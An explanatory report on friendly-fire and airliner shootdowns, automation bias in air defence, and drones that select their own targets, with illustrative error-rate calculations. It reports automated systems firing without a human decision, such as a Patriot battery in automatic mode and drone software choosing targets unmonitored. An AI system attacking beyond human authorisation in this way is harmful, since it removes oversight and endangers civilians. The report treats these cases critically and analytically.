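During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two coalition jets. On 23 March, one hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between the two incidents, an American F-16's instruments warned its pilot that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, and destroyed it without hurting anyone.

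The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry's findings on the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class covered missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq was likely to have. They were broad enough to include a returning friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew sent the jet an IFF query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed without the aircrew knowing. The battery also lacked one set of IFF codes.

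The battery was working largely on its own because its communications equipment had not arrived from the United States. This left its crew with a poor picture of the air traffic around it. They had about a minute to decide, and fired because they believed the missile was heading for them. The inquiry noted that Patriot crews had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

The shootdown of the Navy F/A-18 involved even more automation. Scharre (2018) recounts in *Army of None* that Patriot operators saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile, probably a false track caused by interference between radars. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The battery had been set to automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, without anyone deciding to attack the aircraft.

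A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but crews in Iraq faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, giving the system perhaps millions of chances to make a mistake, so even a very small error rate could kill someone. The board also reported that identification-friend-or-foe systems had performed poorly in exercises before the war and that nobody had fixed the problem. It recommended giving operators more control.

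Hawley, a psychologist who studied the incidents for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that putting a person in charge was not enough. Crews spent long periods watching a system that was usually right, then had seconds to notice that it was wrong. Hawley wanted them to have the expertise to question it, which takes much longer to acquire than the ability to work the controls.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that normally alerted them to important events. When the computer missed an event, the students using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without one.

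In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a task closer to air defence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew more used it more carefully. Neither experiment tested trained missile crews, who know their equipment better but have much less time and may think they are about to die.

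### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

Automation played a smaller part when Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner on 8 January 2020. The Boeing 737 had just left Tehran for Kyiv, and all 176 people on board died. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq in revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its air defence crews were expecting the Americans to strike back.

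Iran denied responsibility for three days, then admitted that the Revolutionary Guards had fired. According to the final report that Iran's civil aviation authority published in March 2021, the missiles came from a mobile Tor battery, a short-range system whose crew finds targets by radar and fires at them. The crew had not correctly realigned the radar to north after moving the battery, so every direction it showed was wrong by about 107 degrees. The airliner was south-east of the battery and flying north-west, but the crew's display showed it to the west-south-west and flying north-east, as if it were heading for the capital.

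The operator tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message did not get through. The battery's procedures then required the operator to hold fire. Instead, the operator judged the aircraft to be a threat and launched two missiles about half a minute apart. The airliner's transponder was working throughout, and civil controllers could see the flight normally.

The alignment error explains why the airliner seemed to come from the wrong direction, but the operator could still have noticed that it was climbing steadily after take-off, which an attacking missile would not normally do. A Canadian government team concluded in June 2021 that Iran had not planned the shootdown. The team also found that Iran had blamed junior personnel and had not explained the decisions of senior officials who put batteries on alert next to a working airport. An Iranian military court sentenced ten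 members of the armed forces in 2023.

### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, Russian air defences hit an airliner while defending Grozny, in southern Russia, against drones. The Embraer 190 from Baku was trying to land there when explosions outside the aircraft damaged its controls. The pilots flew it across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

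Russian President Vladimir Putin apologised within days of the crash but did not say that Russia had fired. Kazakhstan's preliminary report, published in February 2025, found that metal objects from outside the aircraft had pierced its fuselage and tail, but did not identify a weapon. In October 2025 Putin acknowledged that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft. He said that Ukrainian drones had been in the area and that the air defence system had suffered technical faults.

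It is unclear from that statement whether the crew mistook the airliner for a drone, which is easier to do when an airliner is flying low and slowly on approach, or fired at a real drone and the missiles went to the larger aircraft instead. In the second case, the guidance would have failed after a correct identification, so a better IFF system might not have prevented it.

Electronic warfare probably made identification harder. The pilots had reported losing satellite navigation near Grozny, where Russia was presumably jamming it to stop the drones. Airliners broadcast a position derived from satellite navigation, so jamming can remove or corrupt it. Their transponders still reply to radar signals, but a missile crew without the right equipment or a link to civil controllers may not see the reply. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, complained that Russia had closed the airspace only after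 its forces hit the aircraft.

### What Article 3 *bis* forbids

A Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in September 1983, killing 269 people. ICAO's members responded the next year by adopting Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which did not come into force until 1998. The article requires states to "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight" and not to endanger the people on board if they intercept an airliner. It leaves intact states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence, which could apply if hijackers use an airliner as a weapon.

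The article does not mention mistakes, but a state is normally responsible for what its armed forces do by mistake. A state could still argue that its forces use weapons "against civil aircraft" only when they know that the aircraft is civil. On that reading, the article would not have covered flight 752, and it would protect passengers least from poorly trained crews, who are the most likely to misidentify an aircraft.

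ICAO's Council supported the stricter reading in May 2025, in its first decision on the merits of a dispute of this kind. It found that Russia had broken its obligations when a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. A Dutch court had earlier concluded that the missile's crew probably thought they were firing at a military aircraft. Russia has appealed the Council's decision to the International Court of Justice. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have brought a similar case against Iran over flight 752. The Council rejected Iran's objection to its jurisdiction in March 2025, and Iran appealed too.

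Article 3 *bis* does not protect military aircraft, so it would not have helped the F-15E crews. It also does not specify when a government should stop civil flights.

### Warning airlines and closing airspace

Article 9 of the Chicago Convention allows a state to close its airspace for military necessity or public safety, but no article expressly requires it to do so. ICAO's standards do require governments to coordinate military activities that could endanger civil aircraft and to publish warnings about them. The *Corfu Channel* judgment against Albania, which had failed to warn ships about mines, also supports a duty to warn.

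A government that knows its air-defence batteries are on alert and may fire at an airliner will struggle to argue that a vague warning was enough. Closing the airspace might be the only precaution that works, but governments often leave it open.

Governments keep airspace over conflicts open partly for financial reasons. Airlines pay to use air traffic services, and closing an airport strands passengers and cuts off trade. Closing airspace also amounts to admitting that the government has lost control of part of it. Before flight 17 was shot down, Ukraine had closed the airspace over the fighting only up to 32,000 feet, and the airliner was at 33,000. The Dutch Safety Board concluded in 2015 that Ukraine had enough reason to close all of it. The board also found that states at war rarely closed their airspace on their own initiative, and that 160 other airliners had crossed the area on the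 day of the shootdown.

Iran had another reason to keep its airspace open in January 2020, because closing it before firing at American bases could have revealed the attack. That reason no longer applied once the missiles had landed, hours before flight 752 took off. Instead of closing the airspace, Iran relied on its air defences to approve each departure, which could work only if every battery received the information. The United States had already judged the danger clear enough to ban its own airlines from Iranian airspace that night.

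Frequent drone attacks make it harder to decide when to close airports. A country under nightly attack cannot keep its airports closed indefinitely, but short closures work only if it detects the drones early and reaches every aircraft about to land. At Grozny, an airliner was already on approach when the danger arose, so Russia needed to warn the pilots and stop its air-defence batteries from firing, as well as close the airport to new arrivals.

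### What drones do to identification

Drone attacks can make silence seem like stronger evidence that an aircraft is hostile than it is. If 100 hostile drones replace the 2 hostile aircraft in the earlier example, the 200 friendly aircraft still include 4 silent ones on average, so only 4 of 104 silent tracks, or about 4 per cent, are friendly. A crew could fire on silent tracks and be right almost every time, which would give it less reason to check for the friendly aircraft among them.

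Friendly drones, by contrast, make a silent aircraft more likely to be friendly. Small ones often carry no IFF equipment because it adds weight and cost, and because a captured set might reveal something about the codes. If 50 of them join the original 200 friendly and 2 hostile aircraft, about 54 friendly aircraft will be silent. A silent track will then be friendly 96 per cent of the time, and IFF will be almost useless for deciding whether to shoot.

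Speed and height can distinguish a propeller-driven drone from a fighter, but less easily from a light aircraft or helicopter. Jet-powered drones overlap in speed and height with a wider range of crewed aircraft. Drones also draw fighters into areas where missile crews are already looking for targets, as happened in the Red Sea and probably over Kuwait.

American forces made another such mistake on 4 December 2026, when an F-16 went down near the coast of Oman after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The incident followed Iranian drone and missile launches near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and survived. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether a weapon had hit the jet. The Pentagon then announced that it would stop using the term "friendly fire", according to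 *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). The investigation continues, and CENTCOM has not said whether drones caused the confusion.

### Where automation would have helped

More automatic firing would probably have made the Patriot losses worse. The software had misclassified the Tornado, so a battery that did not wait for its crew would have hit the jet sooner. In the Navy F/A-18 case, automatic mode removed the last human decision. Better software could have helped by narrowing the criteria for classifying a track as a missile, comparing each track with planned flight routes and warning the crew when a classification was uncertain.

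The most useful automation on the Gettysburg would have been a clear warning that the IFF and data link were unreliable. A computer could also have kept a record that the returning jets were labelled friendly earlier in the evening and shown the crew when that label changed. If the ship had been firing automatically, it might have shot at the third jet as well, because it was using the same false information.

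For flight 752, an automatic alignment check could have prevented the first mistake, which left the radar misaligned by 107 degrees. Comparing radar echoes with civil transponder broadcasts would also have helped, but only if the comparison was carefully designed. A simple program would have found an airliner with no echo in one place and an echo with no transponder in another, and could have labelled the echo hostile. A better program would have detected that every airliner was displaced by the same angle. The system could also have blocked the launch until the command centre replied, but such a block could leave a battery defenceless if a real attack cut its communications.

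Whether a launch lock or faster data sharing would have helped over Kuwait depends on why the F/A-18 pilot fired, if the aircraft was an F/A-18. A lock that blocked launches at any aircraft giving a valid friendly reply would have saved the F-15Es if they were replying and the pilot ignored or never saw the reply. If all three had the wrong codes, the lock would not have prevented the launches. If a controller or computer had already labelled the formation hostile, sharing that label faster could have brought more Kuwaiti fighters into the attack.

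At Grozny, an automatic link between civil controllers and missile batteries could have marked the airliner's approach path as a no-fire zone. This would have helped whether the missile crew mistook the airliner for a drone or fired at a real drone nearby, as long as the link relied on radar rather than the satellite signals that the defenders were jamming.

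## Drones that select their own targets

Nobody has shown publicly that any of the drones that strayed into Poland, Romania, Finland or the Baltic states selected its own target. Armed drones of the Harpy type have selected radars as targets for decades, but the public evidence of drones selecting people is thin. It consists mainly of one paragraph in a United Nations report, one Ukrainian drone maker's account and the wreckage of a few Russian drones.

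### Munitions that home on radar

The Israeli Harpy can circle for up to nine hours waiting for a radar to transmit. If the radar's signals match a list chosen by people, the Harpy dives on it without human approval. The long flight time matters because air defence crews often switch off their radars to avoid attack but eventually have to switch them on again. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Rešlová), a case study in the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reprints this description along with the ICRC's own account of such weapons. The ICRC calls the stored description that triggers an attack a "target profile", meaning a general approximation of a type of target.

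A Harpy's target profile is a set of radar signals, so it is unlikely to attack civilians by mistake. Zachary Kallenborn, an American weapons analyst, noted that a child walking down the street will not be carrying a high-powered radar. But the signal identifies a radar's type, not its owner, and neighbouring countries often buy the same equipment. If a Harpy strayed into a neutral country, an air defence crew there might switch on a radar to track it and so transmit the signal the drone was searching for.

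### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries a warhead. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using a camera and image-recognition software. It became famous because of a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country. The Panel described a 2020 offensive near Tripoli in which forces of the UN-recognised government drove back those of Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It also wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

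That statement describes how the weapons were programmed. The passage does not give the date or place of any Kargu-2 attack, the number used or the name of anyone killed, and the word "or" leaves open whether remotely piloted drones did the hunting. The Panel's phrase "significant casualties" refers to the Pantsir air defence systems of Haftar's forces, though the technology site The Verge took it to mean their soldiers. Howitzers and rocket launchers were firing in the same offensive, so even a confirmed death would be hard to attribute to one weapon.

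For this part of the report, the Panel cited confidential military contacts, UN mission reports, research papers, its own analysis and social media. *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, published on the French military affairs site Theatrum Belli, objects that nobody could know the drones had flown without an operator unless they had equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals. Kallenborn, who read the report as strongly implying autonomous use, conceded that a Kargu-2 attacking autonomously looks exactly like one under manual control.

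Turkey denied the claim. EurAsian Times reported that Özgür Güleryüz, chief executive of the manufacturer STM, said an operator has to press a button. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said the armed forces' procedure for the final order ruled out such an attack (TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*). Both men had an interest in denying it, and STM had advertised the drone's machine-learning software for use against vehicles and people. STM (2025) later showed a video of six Kargus detecting a mock vehicle and a group of personnel, then dividing automatically so that three dived at each. The video is evidence of the software's abilities in 2025, not of how operators used the drones in Libya five years earlier. Autonomous attacks there were possible but have not been proved.

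### "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces had used ten fully autonomous quadcopters against Russian soldiers near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays the interview. According to Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, the operators sent the drones towards the battlefield and then switched them to a mode in which software searched for targets inside a defined area. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. People chose the area and the time, but the software selected the targets, and nobody had a video feed to watch or a link through which to stop the attack.

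Nobody watched the attacks, but Ukrainian forces flew piloted drones over the area afterwards and found what Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". On a busy front, artillery or another drone could have killed them. The claim also comes from one man who sells drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out. The story is slightly more credible because it embarrasses Ukraine, whose rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack. But officials at the same event said that the government was discussing with companies whether to relax those rules.

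Kokhanovskyy described the attack as a test, and an academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that it must have shown that human control works better. Kokhanovskyy's next product is more cautious. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that he was building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that would still need a human, but only for the last step.

### The drone at Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case occurred on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya, a small winged Russian drone, killed three civilians at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine. The drone hit a wall on its way to a petrol station, and the debris killed them, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

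Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times that software had guided a Russian Molniya drone without an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their evidence. The drone was one of about six flying together, none of which was transmitting. The Molniyas had cameras but no antenna for communicating with an operator, and each contained an Nvidia minicomputer costing a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted the computer, so the investigators could examine its contents. They found stored images of terrain, which help a drone keep to its route, and code that they said showed which kinds of object it would attack.

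According to this account, people chose the petrol station as the destination. As the drone approached, its software was meant to pick the exact point of impact, perhaps a propane tank, by comparing the camera image with what it had learned in training. Nobody could approve or cancel that choice.

A wreck with readable code is much stronger evidence than the Panel had in Libya, but the investigators belong to one side of the war, and neither of the two wrecks that reporters photographed was the drone that killed the three people. The deaths also do not show that the software chose badly, because people had sent the armed drone to a petrol station in a city and it crashed before it got there. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones around Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said his country was testing target-selecting systems in Crimea, where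 no deaths from them have been reported.

*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, concludes that nobody has yet fielded a drone that performs every step itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. Elsewhere the paper describes Russia as already fielding "fully autonomous systems". The two statements are consistent only if a "fully autonomous" system need not perform every step itself. The Zaporizhzhia drones, which flew to a destination set by people but apparently chose the final target themselves, would count under this looser meaning.

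CSIS also wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover command software that selects targets and assigns drones to them. With such software, even a drone with no camera could be attacking a target that a computer selected, and nothing in its wreckage would show this.

### Uncrewed wingmen

Several air forces are developing armed uncrewed jets to fly beside crewed fighters. The first two prototypes in the American programme, Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, which flew in 2025. The software flies the aircraft, keeps formation and shares sensor data, while a person in a nearby fighter or elsewhere assigns tasks. Small Wars Journal describes the American approach as increasing autonomy in sensing and coordination while keeping the decision to use force under human control.

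In a December 2025 trial, an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile after the crew of a radar aircraft authorised the shot. These jets are far more sophisticated than a Molniya, but their operators intend to give them less freedom to choose targets. There is no public evidence that one has selected its own target in combat.

### Why jamming pushes guidance on board

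A cheap piloted drone relies on satellite signals to determine its position and on a radio link that carries video to the operator and commands back. Jamming the satellite signals can send the drone off course, as happened to Ukrainian drones on their way to the Baltic ports. If the link is jammed, the operator's screen goes blank and the drone may fall.

Even without a jammer, the ground can block the link. Over flat country, an operator 20 km from the target with an antenna 2 metres high loses line of sight once the drone drops below about 12 metres. Trees and buildings block it sooner. The operator therefore tends to lose the picture in the last seconds of the attack, when it matters most.

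Engineers first dealt with jamming by automating the final dive, as on the Switchblade 600, so that jamming no longer matters once the operator has marked a target. Smith found that systems in use by March 2026 could also navigate on their own and continue under jamming, although a person still had to choose the target. Automating the dive does not help if the link fails before the operator has found a target. The next step is to let the software search for one, which may need no new hardware because the drone already has a camera and a computer.

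A drone that searches for targets on its own does not have to transmit, so it is harder to detect. It also needs fewer people to operate it. According to CSIS, a typical strike by one small piloted drone takes three to six people.

The defenders then need something other than a jammer. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian article on AI guidance, discusses dummy targets for this purpose. A convincing plywood launcher can draw in a drone that attacks whatever resembles a launcher, but such a drone may also attack a harmless object that happens to look like one.

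### A map limit moves with the navigation error

The obvious way to keep such a drone out of a neighbouring country is to draw a boundary on its map. The drone's software then compares its estimated position with the permitted area and blocks any attack outside it. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose and bombed its own target but relied on a map that people had drawn.

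The software can check only the drone's estimated position. Suppose a drone is flying north along Russia's border with Estonia, and its map limit forbids attacks west of the border. If false satellite signals place the drone 10 km east of its true position, the software will permit attacks up to 10 km inside Estonia. For example, when the drone is 5 km inside Estonia, the software calculates that it is 5 km inside Russia and permits an attack.

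The planners could draw the line 10 km short of the border, which would be just enough for this error but not for a larger one. A drone that has lost its satellite signals and flies with a steady heading error of 5 degrees would cross that margin after about 115 km. Software can detect the loss of signals and widen the margin automatically. Spoofing is harder to guard against, because false signals may produce a position that looks precise.

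A drone can check its position against stored terrain images of the kind found at Zaporizhzhia, even when satellite signals are jammed. The images work less well in cloud, snow or darkness, and over open sea there is no terrain to match. A drone crossing the Baltic or the Gulf would therefore have to rely on its other instruments in areas where several countries' ships and coasts are close together.

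### Twenty wrong attacks

A recogniser trained on types of vehicle cannot identify a vehicle's owner or the country the vehicle is in. Poland, for example, has Leopard 2 tanks and has given some to Ukraine. A Russian drone trained to attack Ukrainian Leopards would also identify Polish ones as targets. National markings are small, and crews often cover them. Software could use location to distinguish the two armies' tanks, but only if the drone's estimated position were correct.

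A drone's software can also mistake harmless objects for targets. Suppose that 100 drones stray over a neutral country and that each one's camera passes over 200 cars, sheds and pieces of farm machinery. If the software wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of these to a military target, the expected number of false matches is 100 × 200 × 0.001, or 20. With nobody to intervene, drones that can attack repeatedly would make about 20 mistaken attacks. One-way drones, which can attack only once, would make slightly fewer. The chance that a drone passes 200 objects without a false match is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent, so roughly 18 of the 100 would attack a harmless object.

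These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a good record on the battlefield is a poor guide to how drones would perform over a neutral country. If the same drones made 60 correct attacks and 20 wrong ones on a battlefield, three-quarters of their attacks would hit real targets. Over a neutral country, only the 20 wrong attacks would remain, because there are no lawful targets there unless one of the warring sides is operating from it. The calculation leaves out the neutral country's own army. If its tanks are of a type on the target list, drones with a more accurate recogniser would attack more of them.

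The drones would probably also make similar errors. If all 100 ran the same software, and it mistook one common design of grain silo for a missile launcher, they could attack silos across a whole province. A government trying to work out whether the attacks were deliberate would see a pattern.

### Recall, self-destruction and lost links

Recalling a drone requires a working receiver on board and someone who knows that the drone has strayed. The jamming that made autonomy attractive can also block the recall signal, and the drones at Zaporizhzhia had no antenna to receive one. A receive-only antenna would help without revealing the drone's position, but the owner would still not know where the drone was. Radar operators in the neighbouring country might detect it, but they would then have to contact the right headquarters in another country within minutes.

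A drone can be set to destroy itself at a given position or after a given time. The first method relies on the same faulty position estimate as the map limit. A timer doesn't need that estimate, but it has to allow for the whole planned flight. At 100 knots, a 900 km flight takes nearly five hours, so a drone that crossed a border after four hours would have most of an hour left to search. Blowing up the drone also scatters falling fragments, which is dangerous over a town. Disarming the warhead and letting the drone crash is safer if the mechanism works. One of the drones that fell near Kouvola in Finland still had a live warhead.

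Designers can also program a drone to fly home, circle, land, carry on or hold fire when it loses its link. Holding fire is the best of these rules for a neutral country because, unlike flying home, it does not require accurate navigation. But the enemy can trigger it with a jammer. If a force faced jamming every day, its drones would stop attacking whenever they met a competent defender, and the force would be tempted to switch the rule off.

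These remedies suit an uncrewed wingman better than a Molniya. The wingman is expensive enough that its owner wants it back, and it may fly close to the crewed aircraft directing it, which makes the link between them harder to jam.

### Could a drone that looks first be safer?

Some specialists argue that machines could be more careful than people. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, set out their case in a 2013 report that Rešlová reprints in part. They say machines should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, whose standards are not always very high. They add that states might even have a duty to use machines if they could obey the laws of war better than people do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block unlawful attacks.

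Automated target selection compares even better in the case of drones that stray across borders, because no one makes a decision at the end of a standard Geran-2's flight. The one that hit the ten-storey apartment building in Galați had no known sensor for detecting what was there. Software that had to find a fuel tank or a warehouse in the camera image before the final dive might well have rejected the building.

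This argument is sound for a drone that flies to set coordinates and attacks only if its recogniser matches the object there. If 100 such drones were diverted and each checked one harmless object, a false-match rate of 0.1 per cent would produce an average of 0.1 wrong attacks. If the 100 drones instead used the same software to search for targets, each viewing 200 harmless objects on the way, they would make about 18 wrong attacks, or 20 if they could attack more than once. A searching drone may even be more dangerous than one with no recogniser, because it heads for things that look like vehicles and fuel tanks, which often have people nearby. Most of the diverted Ukrainian drones came down in open country and hit nothing of value.

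After a veto, the drone is still armed and in the air, with no destination. A veto also wastes the drone whenever smoke or cloud hides a genuine target, so a commander short of drones may prefer to do without the veto.

Trials could settle much of this. A test team could feed false positions to blind, checking and searching drones over ground with ordinary traffic, buildings and friendly military vehicles but no enemy targets. The team would count the simulated attacks, record where the other drones came down, and repeat the flights at night and in snow. The useful figure is the number of false matches per object viewed. Manufacturers have more reason to advertise the share of enemy targets hit, but that figure is almost no help in predicting how a drone would behave over a neutral country.

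Wreckage from real incidents could provide the rest, but only if investigators can read the data in it. Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous drones may leave little evidence, since there is no operator's log or video feed. The computers at Zaporizhzhia were unusually informative because Russia had not encrypted them. If a drone's computer were encrypted, investigators in a neutral country might be unable to tell whether its software had targeted a building or the drone had fallen on it.

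## Whether shooting down a drone leads to wider conflict

Russia did not visibly retaliate after NATO fighters shot down some of its drones over Poland in September 2025, and Latvia responded to the explosion at Rēzekne with protests and resignations rather than force. Nobody died in either case. Many officials and scholars believe that governments find restraint easier when they lose a machine but no crew. The evidence comes from a handful of incidents and from wargames, in which people decide how to respond to an invented crisis. Nearly all of it is about drones being shot down, with very little about drones killing people.

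### The Global Hawk near the Strait of Hormuz

Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk on 20 June 2019. The RQ-4 is a large, unarmed surveillance drone that flies itself along a planned route, while operators on the ground watch its sensors and can change its course. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) puts the price of the downed drone at $130 million.

The two governments disagreed about where the drone was. U.S. Air Forces Central Command (2019) said it was about 34 km from the Iranian coast and had not entered Iranian airspace at any time. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations wrote in a *Letter dated 20 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative* (2019) that the drone had flown to the port of Chabahar with its identification equipment off and had entered Iranian airspace on the way back, despite repeated radio warnings. The letter included coordinates near Kouh-e Mobarak,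 on the Gulf of Oman.

By the American measurement, the drone was only 12 km outside the 22 km limit of territorial airspace. An RQ-4 covers that distance in little more than a minute at its usual cruising speed of about 310 knots. The two governments may also have measured from different lines. The United States gave the distance from land, but states measure their territorial waters from a baseline. Iran draws parts of its baseline offshore, which the United States disputes. Iran said it had recovered pieces of the drone from its own waters, but wreckage from a high-flying aircraft can land several kilometres from where the missile hit.

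Iran claimed self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but it is hard to call an unarmed drone taking pictures an armed attack. Its better argument was that it had the right to defend its airspace. The United States also complained that Iran had fired close to the air corridors between Dubai and Muscat and might have endangered airliners.

The United States prepared to strike back. Naval Today's *CENTCOM releases video of US Navy BAMS-D shoot down* (2019) cites a New York Times report that preparations were well under way when the operation abruptly stopped. President Trump said he called it off after hearing that about 150 people might die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". According to Lin-Greenberg, the United States carried out a cyber attack instead.

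The World (2022) concluded that the incident did not lead to a broader war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's explanation supports this, although he also cited the Iranian deaths that a strike would have caused. The absence of a pilot on board made restraint easier to justify but did not guarantee it. American officials came close to killing people over the loss of a drone, and one person's late decision prevented it.

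The Iranians said they had drawn the same distinction when choosing what to shoot at. The Iran Primer, a site that collected Iranian statements, quotes the commander Amirali Hajizadeh as saying that an American P-8 patrol aircraft with 35 people on board had also entered Iranian airspace and that Iran had spared it. Iran is the only source for this claim, and a P-8 normally carries a crew of nine. If the claim is true, the drone was more likely to be attacked because it had no crew.

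Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the militia it blamed. A crowd then stormed the American embassy compound in Baghdad, and a week after the rocket attack the United States killed General Soleimani. The contractor's death was therefore not the only cause, but the response went much further than anything the United States had done about the drone.

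### The Reaper over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea. The United States said its crew was flying the drone on a surveillance mission. According to the American military, the fighters dumped fuel on the Reaper and flew in front of it for about half an hour, until one of them struck its propeller and the crew had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre. The Pentagon then published video showing a fighter releasing fuel as it approaches and, after a break in the footage, a bent blade on the drone's propeller.

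The United States summoned Russia's ambassador, and the two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. Russia nominated its pilots for medals. American drones soon resumed flights over the Black Sea, reportedly further south than before.

The lack of a crew does not by itself explain this restraint. The United States was already trying hard to avoid a direct war with Russia, and its officials could not say whether the Russian pilot had meant to hit the drone. The fatal EP-3 collision of 2001 also ended without fighting, even though China held the American plane's crew of 24 for 11 days. The lack of a crew did make a practical difference in 2023, because nobody needed rescuing and Russia had no prisoners to bargain over. Having no pilot aboard may also have encouraged the Russians to take risks with the Reaper. In July 2023 another Russian fighter damaged a Reaper over Syria with a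 flare.

Lin-Greenberg compares Russia's responses to two shootdowns by Turkey. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, though it did not attack Turkey itself. However, Russia had never admitted that the drone was its own, so it could hardly retaliate for losing it.

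An older case does not fit the pattern. In 1969, North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people. The United States mobilised a large force, as Lin-Greenberg notes, but President Nixon never used it to strike. Another administration nearly attacked after a shootdown that killed no one.

### Jamming a drone near Malmö

Sweden stopped a suspected Russian drone on 26 February 2026 without firing at it. The Swedish patrol boat Rapp was following the Russian intelligence ship Zhigulevsk through Swedish waters in the Öresund, the strait between Sweden and Denmark. Rapp's crew detected a drone leaving the ship and heading for Malmö, where the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle was in port. They jammed the drone about 10 km from the carrier, and it disappeared from radar. It may have returned to the ship or fallen into the sea.

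Analysts presumed that the drone was an Orlan-10, a small surveillance drone that flies by radio control or along a preset route. There is no public evidence that it was armed or selecting targets. The Zhigulevsk's right of innocent passage did not cover launching aircraft, so Sweden had clear grounds to act. Sweden's defence minister said technical data showed that the drone came from the ship. The Kremlin's spokesman called it absurd to blame Russia just because a Russian ship was nearby.

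Jamming suited this dispute because Sweden could act at once and argue about ownership afterwards. It also left Russia with no wreckage to explain or loss to acknowledge. The drawback was that Sweden did not know where the drone had gone. Rapp's crew had the unusual advantage of already following the ship when the drone took off.

Jamming would not work against every drone. The drones at Zaporizhzhia had no antenna for receiving commands, so there was no control link to jam. Jamming a one-way attack drone could move the explosion elsewhere, possibly to another country.

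### Seven teams and a missing aircraft

Real incidents differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of having a crew on board. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to isolate it with wargames that differed only in whether the aircraft had a crew.

The 28 participants all had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or drone operations. Lin-Greenberg divided them at random into seven teams, which acted as planning cells at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia is in a territorial dispute with Dakastan, an American ally. Katunia uses a surface-to-air missile to shoot down an American surveillance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed MQ-1 Predator, a remotely piloted drone. The other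 three learned that it was an MC-12 and that its crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

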